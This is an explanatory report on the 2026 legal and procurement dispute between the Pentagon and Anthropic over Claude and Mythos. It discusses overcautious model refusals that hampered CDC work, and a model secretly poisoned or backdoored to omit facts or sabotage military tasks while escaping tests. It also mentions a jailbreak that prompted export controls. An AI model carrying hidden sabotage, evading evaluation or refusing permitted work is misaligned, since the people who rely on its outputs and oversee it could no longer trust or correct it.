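A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, which stay the same unless somebody trains the model again. People who use Claude on Anthropic's website send their prompts to computers the company runs, so Anthropic can detect misuse, block a request or switch everyone to a new version. In the military's case, Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and has no further role in deploying it.

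Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public sector business, described the company's technology in sworn declarations for the California case. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized their evidence, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military has deployed it, and it cannot see the military's prompts. In April, Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no view of its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

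On this evidence, Anthropic could not carry out the attack Michael feared, because it could neither notice that the military was using Claude for something Anthropic had forbidden nor reach the model in time to interfere.

Nor could Anthropic slip in a change through a routine update. A new version of Claude is a whole new model that replaces the old one, rather than a patch. Before the military uses it, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it run security tests and their own evaluations. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with a baseline and with what people would answer. Anthropic doesn't conduct or supervise this work, though it responds to feedback and requests.

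A company that wanted to disrupt an air campaign this way would have to train a new model, deliver it, and wait for the military to test, approve and install it, by which time the campaign might well be over.

#### Could a deployed model drift?

The drift Michael warned of could affect a service that its supplier keeps changing. But a deployed Claude model does not train on new data, and Ramasamy said it cannot "degrade or change" on its own. Soldiers can give it new documents to read, but these come from the military and do not change the model.

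A fixed model can still go out of date. If an enemy introduces a new missile after Claude's training ends, Claude will lack information about it unless a user provides some. A new version can also be worse than the old one at a particular task, which is one reason to compare the two before switching. These problems are common to language models, whatever the supplier thinks of the Pentagon.

### What the government stopped contesting

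Michael repeated the shutdown claim in a court declaration on March 17, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed Anthropic's access to Claude again but wrote only about the risk from updates.

By summer the government had dropped this point in the California case. Its lawyers wrote that whether Anthropic had real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They offered no evidence against the two executives' account and used Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in their own argument. They objected, however, that Anthropic should have sent his declaration to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. Lin answered that Anthropic had learned the Pentagon's reasons only after it sued.

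Kaplan and Ramasamy work for Anthropic, so their statements alone would not be conclusive. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and were in the best position to find a hidden connection back to the company. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions", but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. Together, these points are strong evidence that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model.

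Anthropic's one power over its military customers was to refuse to sell them the next model. Thayer, whose brief was the only one from an outside party to support the government in Washington, argued that a supplier who can "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. He is right about withholding, because a military that plans around the newest Claude loses something if the supply stops. But the model it already has would keep working, and any company can decline a future sale.

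### The case for worrying about the next model

The government's lawyers called the remaining danger "model poisoning". They feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behavior to suit the company's own moral and policy judgments before the Pentagon received it. Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models would not prevent this, because the model would already be altered when it was delivered.

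The Pentagon's best argument starts from the opacity of AI models, which Michael stressed in his memo. A buyer has to judge a model mainly by its behavior, and the supplier decides much of that behavior in training. Anthropic is open about this. The D.C. Circuit quoted Kaplan's statement that training teaches Claude to respect "values such as individual privacy and political freedom", and Amodei's that it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Most customers would find those values unobjectionable, but an intelligence analyst may have lawful reasons to invade someone's privacy. A supplier could probably also shape a model's values without telling the buyer.

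Tests might not reveal the change, because testers can try only a limited number of prompts and a planted behavior might appear only in a situation they had not thought of. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, have shown that hidden behavior in a language model can survive safety training and escape notice in tests. An undetected change could be worse than a shutdown. If Claude stopped working, an officer would know to use something else, but if it left one important fact out of an intelligence summary, the officer might trust the summary.

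At the May 19 hearing, the judges in Washington pressed both sides on whether the "black box" nature of Claude justified the designation, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one "everyone knows they will need three months from now", since AI would be "totally different" by then. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described the exchange as putting Anthropic on the defensive.

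Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon could avoid a poisoned update by keeping the Claude it had already tested, but within months it would be using an outdated model while its adversaries used newer ones. Hegseth's January strategy made keeping an older version even harder. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to look for deliberately hidden behavior.

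### What testing can and cannot answer

Anthropic's first argument was that the Pentagon tests every model and decides when to install it. The government did not dispute that it had this control. If a new version of Claude looked suspicious, officials could test it for longer, keep the old version or buy a competitor's model. The 30-day target was the Pentagon's own policy, and Hegseth could have relaxed it for a supplier he distrusted.

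Lin found that the tests include the scenarios in which the Pentagon intends to use Claude. They would therefore have a good chance of revealing a planted behavior that affected routine military work, but might miss one that appeared only in rare circumstances. Michael did not discuss testing in his memo, and the government later offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic introduced.

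That silence hurt the government in court, where it had to answer Anthropic's evidence. The silence doesn't prove that the tests would catch a determined saboteur, and the research on hidden behavior is a reason to doubt that they would. But the Pentagon's control over installation weakens the claim of urgency. No poisoned model could enter a military system until officials let it in, so they had time to tell Anthropic about their concerns and hear its answer.

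### Why only Anthropic?

The same worry applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that many suppliers of ordinary military software could also hide an unwanted function in an update.

A supplier's agreement to "all lawful uses" does not remove the risk either. An honest company could sign the term and still deliver a poisoned model because of one disloyal engineer, and a hostile intelligence service would probably find it easier to recruit an engineer than to turn a whole company. The Pentagon would need good tests for all its suppliers to guard against this.

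The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Distrust may justify buying from another company, but the Pentagon should have had some evidence that Anthropic would commit sabotage before calling it a likely saboteur, and it had little. Lin wrote that the government had identified no "articulable basis" to believe that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to.

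Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented in Washington, raised the same problem at the May hearing: "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness." Anthropic also had strong reasons not to sabotage a military model. If caught, it would risk criminal charges, and its commercial customers would wonder whether it had sabotaged their models too.

### Sabotage and open refusal

Openly training a model to refuse a task is different from secretly training it to fail, because sabotage works only if the customer does not know about it. Claude, for example, is supposed to refuse to help make a nerve agent. Anthropic says so publicly, and a tester can check it in minutes, so a customer who needs that kind of help can decide not to buy Claude.

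Some refusals fall between these cases. For example, nobody at Anthropic appears to have intended the refusals that hampered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But a supplier has good reason to help fix an accident once it knows about it, as Anthropic did for the agency.

The distinction between sabotage and open refusal matters under Section 3252 because the law requires a risk that an adversary might subvert a system. Lin read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks". She found support in the 2010 Senate report, which described a fear that suppliers might introduce "counterfeit or malicious code" and other defects. A deliberately poisoned model would fit this definition if an adversary were behind it, but an announced refusal or an accident would not.

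Section 4713 is less clear, because it requires no adversary and covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design to "deny" its use. Under a literal reading, a company that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated the design to deny a use, even if it tells every customer beforehand. The majority in Washington accepted Claude's built-in restrictions as partial support for the designation.

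Anthropic cited the Oxford English Dictionary's definitions of "sabotage", "malice" and "manipulation" to support its narrower reading, which requires hostile intent. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the more specific words before it. That would help Anthropic, because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function".

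The literal reading also covers many harmless products. A drone maker that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports has built in a refusal too, and the military may sometimes need to fly there. The government could answer that the law would protect such a company by requiring findings that action is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But those limits apply only after someone has decided that the drone maker is a supply chain risk.

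Even the literal reading does not easily cover the two restrictions that started the dispute, because they were only contract terms, which can limit how a customer may use a model but do not change its design.

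## What contractors had to do and how Claude was removed, March to October 2026

In a memorandum to senior military leaders, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave instructions for the officers and companies already using Claude. The letters Anthropic received on March 4 contained no such instructions. Some accounts date the memorandum March 5, but the copy CBS News obtained is dated March 6. Davies's office sent it out on Monday, March 9, the day Anthropic sued.

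### The removal order

Davies gave the whole Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. She told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). She also warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter".

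Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. Contracting officers, who sign and manage government contracts, had 30 days to notify them, and each contractor then had to certify in writing that it had fully complied. Four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that officials also had to put the restriction into "all current and future contracts".

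Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". The part of the Pentagon that wanted the exemption had to send her a plan for reducing the risk. A contractor with no substitute for Claude therefore needed a military customer willing to ask on its behalf. Procurement rules normally let contractors request a waiver, and the trade associations complained that Davies had left them almost no way to do so. One observer quoted by The Star still expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

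On April 2 Davies issued the order again. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two memorandums and found their wording almost identical. But the 180 days now ran from the new date, and Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

The California injunction probably explains the missing phrase. Judge Lin's order blocking the Section 3252 designation took effect at about the time Davies signed the second memorandum. An order to remove a product was easier to defend than one that also repeated a label the court had just blocked. This is an inference from the dates, and the Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's questions.

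The deadline had now moved twice, and one part of the Air Force set an earlier one for its own contractors:

| Document | Date in 2026 | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | February 27 | August 27 |
| Davies's first memorandum | March 6 | September 2 |
| Davies's second memorandum | April 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | July 9 | September 1 |

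### How the duty reached subcontractors

A prime contractor is responsible for everything that goes into its Pentagon work. To certify that it no longer used Claude, it had to ask its subcontractors whether they did, and they had to ask their own suppliers.

General Atomics, which makes military drones, began doing this in April. Its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) told suppliers to read Davies's memorandum, review every order General Atomics had placed with them, and take whatever steps they needed to comply. The company warned that it might contact them to confirm that they had complied. The notice still described Anthropic's products as an "unacceptable supply chain risk", the phrase Davies dropped that month.

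The order took time to reach contractors, which left them less time to comply. The Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until May 21, and its research laboratory sent contractors the notice in the table seven weeks later, on July 9. The laboratory asked them to find all their uses of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, so that its staff would have time to process the paperwork and change contracts. A company that first heard of the order on July 9 therefore had 23 days to find the products and 54 to remove them. Some of the laboratory's contractors had apparently received earlier notices, though. TechNet and the other associations had complained in April of much shorter deadlines, saying that some contracting officers wanted companies to start complying within days or weeks.

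#### What the order covered

The order applied to the tools a contractor used as well as the products it delivered. The trade associations cited a standard procurement clause covering anything a company uses "as part of the performance" of a contract. They said their members therefore had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract".

The removal order went further than the government's reading of Section 3252, which let contractors keep using Claude Code to write software for national security systems. Under the order, a company writing targeting software for a missile would have had to stop using Claude Code for that work, even if no part of Claude ended up in the missile.

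The order did not cover contractors' work for other customers. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* noted that the government had acknowledged in court that Pentagon contractors could keep using Anthropic's products for commercial work. A defense company with a civilian aircraft division, for example, could still use Claude in that division.

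Officials' instructions were not always clear. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force laboratory asked contractors to find Anthropic's products "anywhere in their systems", which, taken literally, would include a company's payroll software. Many contractors would rather give up a useful tool than argue with the office that awards their next contract.

### Code that nobody could trace

Contractors often found it harder to find out where Claude was used than to stop using it, because a contractor knows about its own subscriptions but may not know which of its other suppliers have one.

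ACT (2026), an association of mostly small software developers, gave the D.C. Circuit examples based on talks with its members. In one, a two-person company sold logistics software to a prime contractor and had used Claude Code to write all its testing software. Nothing in the finished product showed this, because AI-written code is ordinary text, like code written by a person. In another, a defense contractor's programmer used more than 800 free software packages written by strangers, any of whom might have used Claude to fix a bug. A third company managed its projects with an online service whose engineers had rebuilt its interface with Claude Code. The company had no right to ask how the engineers had done the work, and no tool could have detected that they used Claude.

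ACT also asked about people who had no Pentagon contract, such as a programmer who uses Claude Code every day to write medical records software for a hospital that also works for the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under Davies's order, the programmer did not put the hospital at legal risk, because Veterans Affairs is a separate department. But ACT's members had also read Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's much broader ban on commercial activity, and small firms rarely have lawyers who can sort out the differences.

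Larger companies said Claude would be hard to replace. TechNet and its partners said that their members used it to write code, check products against government security standards, and find weaknesses that hackers might exploit. Some had found no workable substitute for certain tasks. Some would need at least six months of development and training to reach the same level of security without Claude, about as long as the whole period Davies had allowed.

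Both briefs supported Anthropic, and neither added up the costs or named a company that had lost a contract. ACT's hardest examples depend on a broad reading of the order. The Air Force laboratory's notice covered "products or services provided by Anthropic", and a few lines of code that a hobbyist wrote with Claude's help the year before are not obviously an Anthropic product or service. But contractors had to certify compliance without an authoritative answer on whether such code was covered. A company that knowingly makes a false certification to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, so even a small doubt about old code was reason enough to consult a lawyer.

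The associations had a stronger argument about costs that nobody would refund. ACT said that removing Claude would permanently change how its members used AI, even if a court later overturned the designation. Small companies might also run separate teams or tools for military and civilian customers to be safe.

### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Claude's most important military use was as one component of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which The Jerusalem Post described as a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Reuters had reported that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. A workflow is a series of steps, such as collecting reports about a site, summarizing them and presenting the result to an analyst.

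A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it mainly searched large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and summarized what it found. The work was urgent in March because of the war in Iran. Mark Montgomery, a retired Navy admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day. He said that a person was still involved in the decisions, but that AI was doing analysis that had once taken days.

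Installing another model in such a platform may be quick, but making the workflows reliable again takes longer. Given the same instructions, one model may leave out a detail that another would include, or format its answer in a way that the next step cannot process. Palantir and its military users therefore had to rewrite or at least retest what they had built around Claude, and only people with security clearances could work on the networks involved. Commands that had spent hundreds of hours adapting Claude to their needs had the most to redo.

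Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, told Janes on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

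Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". If Stanley and Michael were both right, Palantir switched between late April and midsummer.

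Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS on October 11 that Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact. He also attributed Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to choose and switch models (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

#### Was the replacement painless?

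Michael went further than Sankar, saying that the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic". He said they also found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

Both men had reasons to say so. Sankar sells a platform whose appeal depends partly on easy switching, and Michael had led the fight with Anthropic. Michael was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with whichever version of Claude the military had used before the dispute, and users might have preferred a newer Claude to that version too.

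One anonymous official was less pleased with the Pentagon's AI. The official paid for Claude at home and said that tasks that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with it. But the complaint was mainly about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, where the official could not build agents or connect a model to an email inbox. Claude might have been just as slow under those limits, so this is poor evidence that the replacement models are worse.

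The military changed models while fighting a war, with no reported breakdown, which suggests that Claude was less indispensable than some officials had thought in February.

Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it, because another company might take the lead within a month.

### The companies that took Claude's place

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Hegseth's announcement. The deal included OpenAI's own safety measures but not the constraints Anthropic had sought. Its timing mattered at least as much as its terms, because it gave officials another willing supplier on the day they dropped Anthropic.

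The Pentagon turned to several suppliers instead of giving OpenAI the monopoly that Anthropic had held. By October, Sankar said, it was using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People building applications on Palantir's platform chose among them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so a customer can run the model on its own computers and keep it even if the developer later objects to how it is used.

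Having several suppliers made the Pentagon less vulnerable if one of them refused to sell its next model. It helped less with the risk of hidden behavior, because the Pentagon now had to test models from at least four suppliers instead of one, although it could also compare the models' answers to the same question.

For unclassified work, the Pentagon also added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil around the end of August. Staff in at least one office were so enthusiastic about AI that an official there refused to look at any work that had not gone through it at least once.

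### Where other contractors drew the line

Some companies dropped Claude before anyone was legally required to. Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures, said that ten of its companies had "backed off" using Claude for defense work and were replacing it. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported his remarks within a week of Hegseth's post, before the designation letters or the removal order had reached contractors. Harstrick said most of the ten had large defense contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly. He described them as giving up Claude only for defense uses.

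Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, also moved quickly and said it would follow the government's direction. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported on March 6 that Lockheed was one of several military contractors cutting ties with Anthropic. Lockheed depends on the Pentagon for much of its income, so it had little to gain from testing the order's limits.

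Microsoft had more to lose by dropping Claude because it offers the model to a huge number of civilian customers, and it decided it could keep doing so. A spokesperson said Claude would remain available to customers other than the Pentagon through Microsoft's office software, its programming site GitHub and its AI Foundry platform, and that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

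Amazon did not immediately comment to reporters. Google rents computers to Anthropic and also sells the Pentagon one of the models that replaced Claude, so it could gain military business from the designation but had good reason to hope that Anthropic's civilian business survived.

Palantir took much the same position as Microsoft. Sankar said in an interview about three weeks after his CBS appearance that he did not regret working with Anthropic and that Palantir still worked with the company (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). Hegseth's original ban would have forbidden that relationship. One of the military's closest software suppliers mentioned the relationship openly in November, which is good evidence that contractors no longer took the ban literally.

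### What it cost Anthropic

In March Anthropic feared much worse, saying that more than 100 enterprise customers had expressed concern, that it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue, and that "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk.

These were the company's own estimates, and it had a strong interest in showing a court serious harm. They seem slightly at odds with Amodei's public assurance that "the vast majority" of customers were unaffected, but they could both be true. Amodei was describing what the designation required, while the larger figure accounted for customers who might leave out of caution. For example, a bank with one small Pentagon contract could lawfully keep Claude for all its other work but still decide that using another model was less trouble.

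Anthropic's total revenue kept growing. Fortune reported in November that it reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third, but a company that size would have had trouble repeating such a jump even without the designation.

The figures show that Anthropic did not suffer the collapse some of its supporters had predicted. They do not show what the company would have earned without the designation, and a loss of several billion dollars could be hard to detect in a business growing that fast. The California injunction also blocked the broadest measures from April onward, so the worst case Anthropic had described was never fully tested. Anthropic probably lost most of its military revenue by the end of September, because the Pentagon canceled its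 contracts with the company and told suppliers to stop using Claude on military work.

### The end of Pentagon use

Michael had promised on September 10 to finish the removal by the end of the month, and the Pentagon apparently did. In a statement the BBC reported on October 5, the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven.

The two California rulings did not prevent the removal, because Lin had never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The Pentagon needed more authority to make contractors remove Claude than to switch its own staff to another model, but it could still rely on Section 4713 for that authority. Michael made this argument in September, saying that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk because the D.C. Circuit, which he considered the more important court, had not issued an injunction. A week earlier, Curi (2026) had reported in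 *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was standing by the exclusion after Lin's ruling. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on September 25, four days before the removal deadline.

Contractors had to act before they knew how either case would end. Breaking Defense pointed out in July that if the government lost, agencies and contractors might have to undo much of the work they were rushing to complete. The full D.C. Circuit could still overturn the designation, which would free contractors to use Claude on military projects again. It is doubtful that they would, since they have already paid to replace it and the Pentagon could continue to prefer other models.

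## The government's other dealings with Anthropic while the label stood, April to December 2026

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. On April 7, five weeks after the formal designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Instead, it gave the model to about 40 organizations, which mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

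Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic stated in a sworn declaration, as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before any outsider received Mythos and later gave government partners access. He also stated that Anthropic put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

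Judge Lin's injunction allowed civilian agencies to work with Anthropic again, but the Section 4713 designation still kept the company out of Pentagon purchases.

### The White House meeting of April 17

Amodei met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, at the White House on April 17. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had announced in March that his department was dropping Claude, joined them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted an explanation of why Wiles had stepped in: "Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama."

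Both sides confirmed the meeting and called it productive. The White House promised similar talks with other AI companies and said the two sides had discussed "opportunities for collaboration", according to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together amid rising fear*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported that officials called the meeting introductory. Trump said "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about it.

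Axios reported that the next steps after the meeting would probably concern how departments other than the Pentagon used Mythos. The meeting does not seem to have been an attempt to settle the Pentagon dispute. Some officials wanted the dispute to end so that they could use Anthropic's tools, but some at the Pentagon still said the company could not be relied on when the military needed it.

### Who was using Mythos?

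Two days after the meeting, Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos. The NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects national security networks, is part of the Pentagon, so Hegseth's department was apparently using a new product from the company it had excluded. But the evidence for this is weaker than for the briefings and the White House meeting.

| Reported dealing | Evidence |
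|---|---|
| Briefings for senior officials, then access for some government partners | Ramasamy's sworn declaration, which the government did not dispute |
| White House meeting of April 17 | Public statements by both sides |
| Testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Press reports |
| Use by the NSA | Two unnamed sources |
| Wider use within the Pentagon | One unnamed source |
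| Deployment at NASA | Press reports that Lin cited in her August ruling |

Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). NASA would have been reversing itself, since it had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services around the time of Trump's order. The press also reported that the White House budget office was setting up rules for agencies to use Mythos.

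Axios reported on April 21 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, was not among the organizations with access to Mythos. Anthropic said it had briefed the agency on the model, though.

On May 1 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". He said the whole government had to harden its networks because of what the model could do, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. He later told a Politico security conference that the Pentagon would not have Anthropic as a vendor, MeriTalk reported.

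Michael may also have come close to confirming the NSA story. ThreatCluster's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Anthropic's Mythos Remains a Supply Chain Risk*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, mentions an NSA evaluation of Mythos and reports him as saying that any use was only for analysis, not operations. If accurate, this would reconcile the Axios report with his insistence that the Pentagon was not buying from Anthropic.

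### The export controls of June

In June the government and Anthropic clashed a second time, over the security of the company's models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use. The model has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards. On June 12 the administration put Fable 5 and the newest version of Mythos under export controls, which restrict foreign access to a technology.

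Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gave two versions of that day. An administration official said the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1:00 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The letter imposing the controls arrived at about 5:30, and by 10:00 users had lost access to Fable.

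News outlets also reported different reasons for the controls. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amazon had warned the administration about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Cybersecurity experts later told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported instead that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. On either account, the government feared what outsiders might do with Anthropic's models, not sabotage by the company.

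Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. A US official told Axios that the Commerce Department's AI center and the NSA decided the first changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the models returned on July 1.

The controls were abrupt, but they led to a more useful exchange than the designation had. Government specialists tested Anthropic's technology, told the company what was still wrong and let it try again. Hegseth had postponed such an exchange in March by invoking the urgent exception in Section 4713.

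The controls were also part of a wider change in how the government handled powerful models. OpenAI had to wait for clearance to release GPT-5.6, and it and Anthropic both objected to the process. Axios reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to create one that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### From "We trust Anthropic" to the cryptography dispute

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Amodei about the June controls and told him that the goal was to take the models offline. By September he was praising the company, telling Axios, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," and "We trust Anthropic." Michael answered on X on September 3 that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defense industry. Curi took the exchange as evidence that the administration was not entirely aligned. Lutnick's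 trust could do little for Anthropic because the decision to withdraw the designation was Hegseth's.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that all six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The Accord did not end the Pentagon dispute, and two weeks after the signing Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case.

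In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and communications secret. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

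Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against the idea that the company wanted to harm American systems, because a saboteur would have kept such weaknesses secret. The NSA's request is weaker evidence about trust. The agency made the same request of OpenAI, which the Pentagon had never labeled a risk, and would have had reason to ask even a company it distrusted to stop.

Anthropic and the Pentagon have not announced a settlement.

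### What Congress did

Congress does not appear to have changed either supply chain law in 2026. The obvious place to do so was the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which had produced Section 3252. The House and Senate versions for fiscal year 2027, *H. R. 8800* (2026) and *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), both came out of committee on June 15.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, reviewed the AI provisions in both bills that July. They found measures on autonomous weapons, competition in AI purchasing and the reporting of AI failures, but described none that would amend Section 3252 or Section 4713. The bills could still amend either section outside their AI provisions, since both sections cover much more than AI.

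Lawmakers also put little pressure on Hegseth over the designation itself. His letters to the congressional committees left out the required discussion of milder measures, but the committees did not ask him for more information. The government treated the omission as harmless, and Lin answered that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper notice. In March Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about AI, but he wanted a briefing on a new committee that is supposed to prepare the Pentagon for more advanced systems. Senator Elissa Slotkin urged the use of Mythos to find weaknesses in software.

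#### Rules on autonomous weapons

Congress paid more attention to autonomous weapons, one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. The main rule on these weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows an officer to assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

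The Pentagon can rewrite this policy because it is the Pentagon's own. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the normal review of a new weapon in cases of "urgent military need". Under the "all lawful uses" term, Claude's use in such weapons would therefore have depended partly on a rule the Pentagon could change. On June 5 Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and make sure the Pentagon adopted AI systems that "respect the chain of command".

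The 2026 defense act, passed before the dispute became public, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive. The House bill for 2027 would go further by requiring an updated policy with procedures for identifying which commanders are responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. The Senate bill would write a much more detailed policy into law. Either bill could address some of Anthropic's concern about autonomous weapons without giving a company any say over those weapons, but neither would make Claude more reliable.

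#### Rules on tampering with AI models

Congress had also already begun to address what the government's lawyers later called model poisoning. Another section of the 2026 act orders the Pentagon to write security standards for AI contractors, covering insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries. The act also requires a common method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, but the method is not due until June 2027 and the first assessments are not due until January 2028. These rules would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, so they fit a risk that the government admitted was common to all such models better than the designation does.

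### Would the government work with a feared saboteur?

Anthropic's supporters could argue from these dealings that officials who really believed the company might poison its models would not want its next model. Lin used the Mythos talks this way in August, along with Michael's "very close" email of March 4.

The argument is stronger for Mythos than for an ordinary chatbot. An agency uses Mythos to search its own systems for vulnerabilities, so a sabotaged version could leave the one most useful to an attacker out of its report. Anthropic also delivered Mythos after its quarrel with the Pentagon, when it had the most reason to be resentful. If the government feared what a resentful supplier might hide in a new model, it had particular reason to refuse this one.

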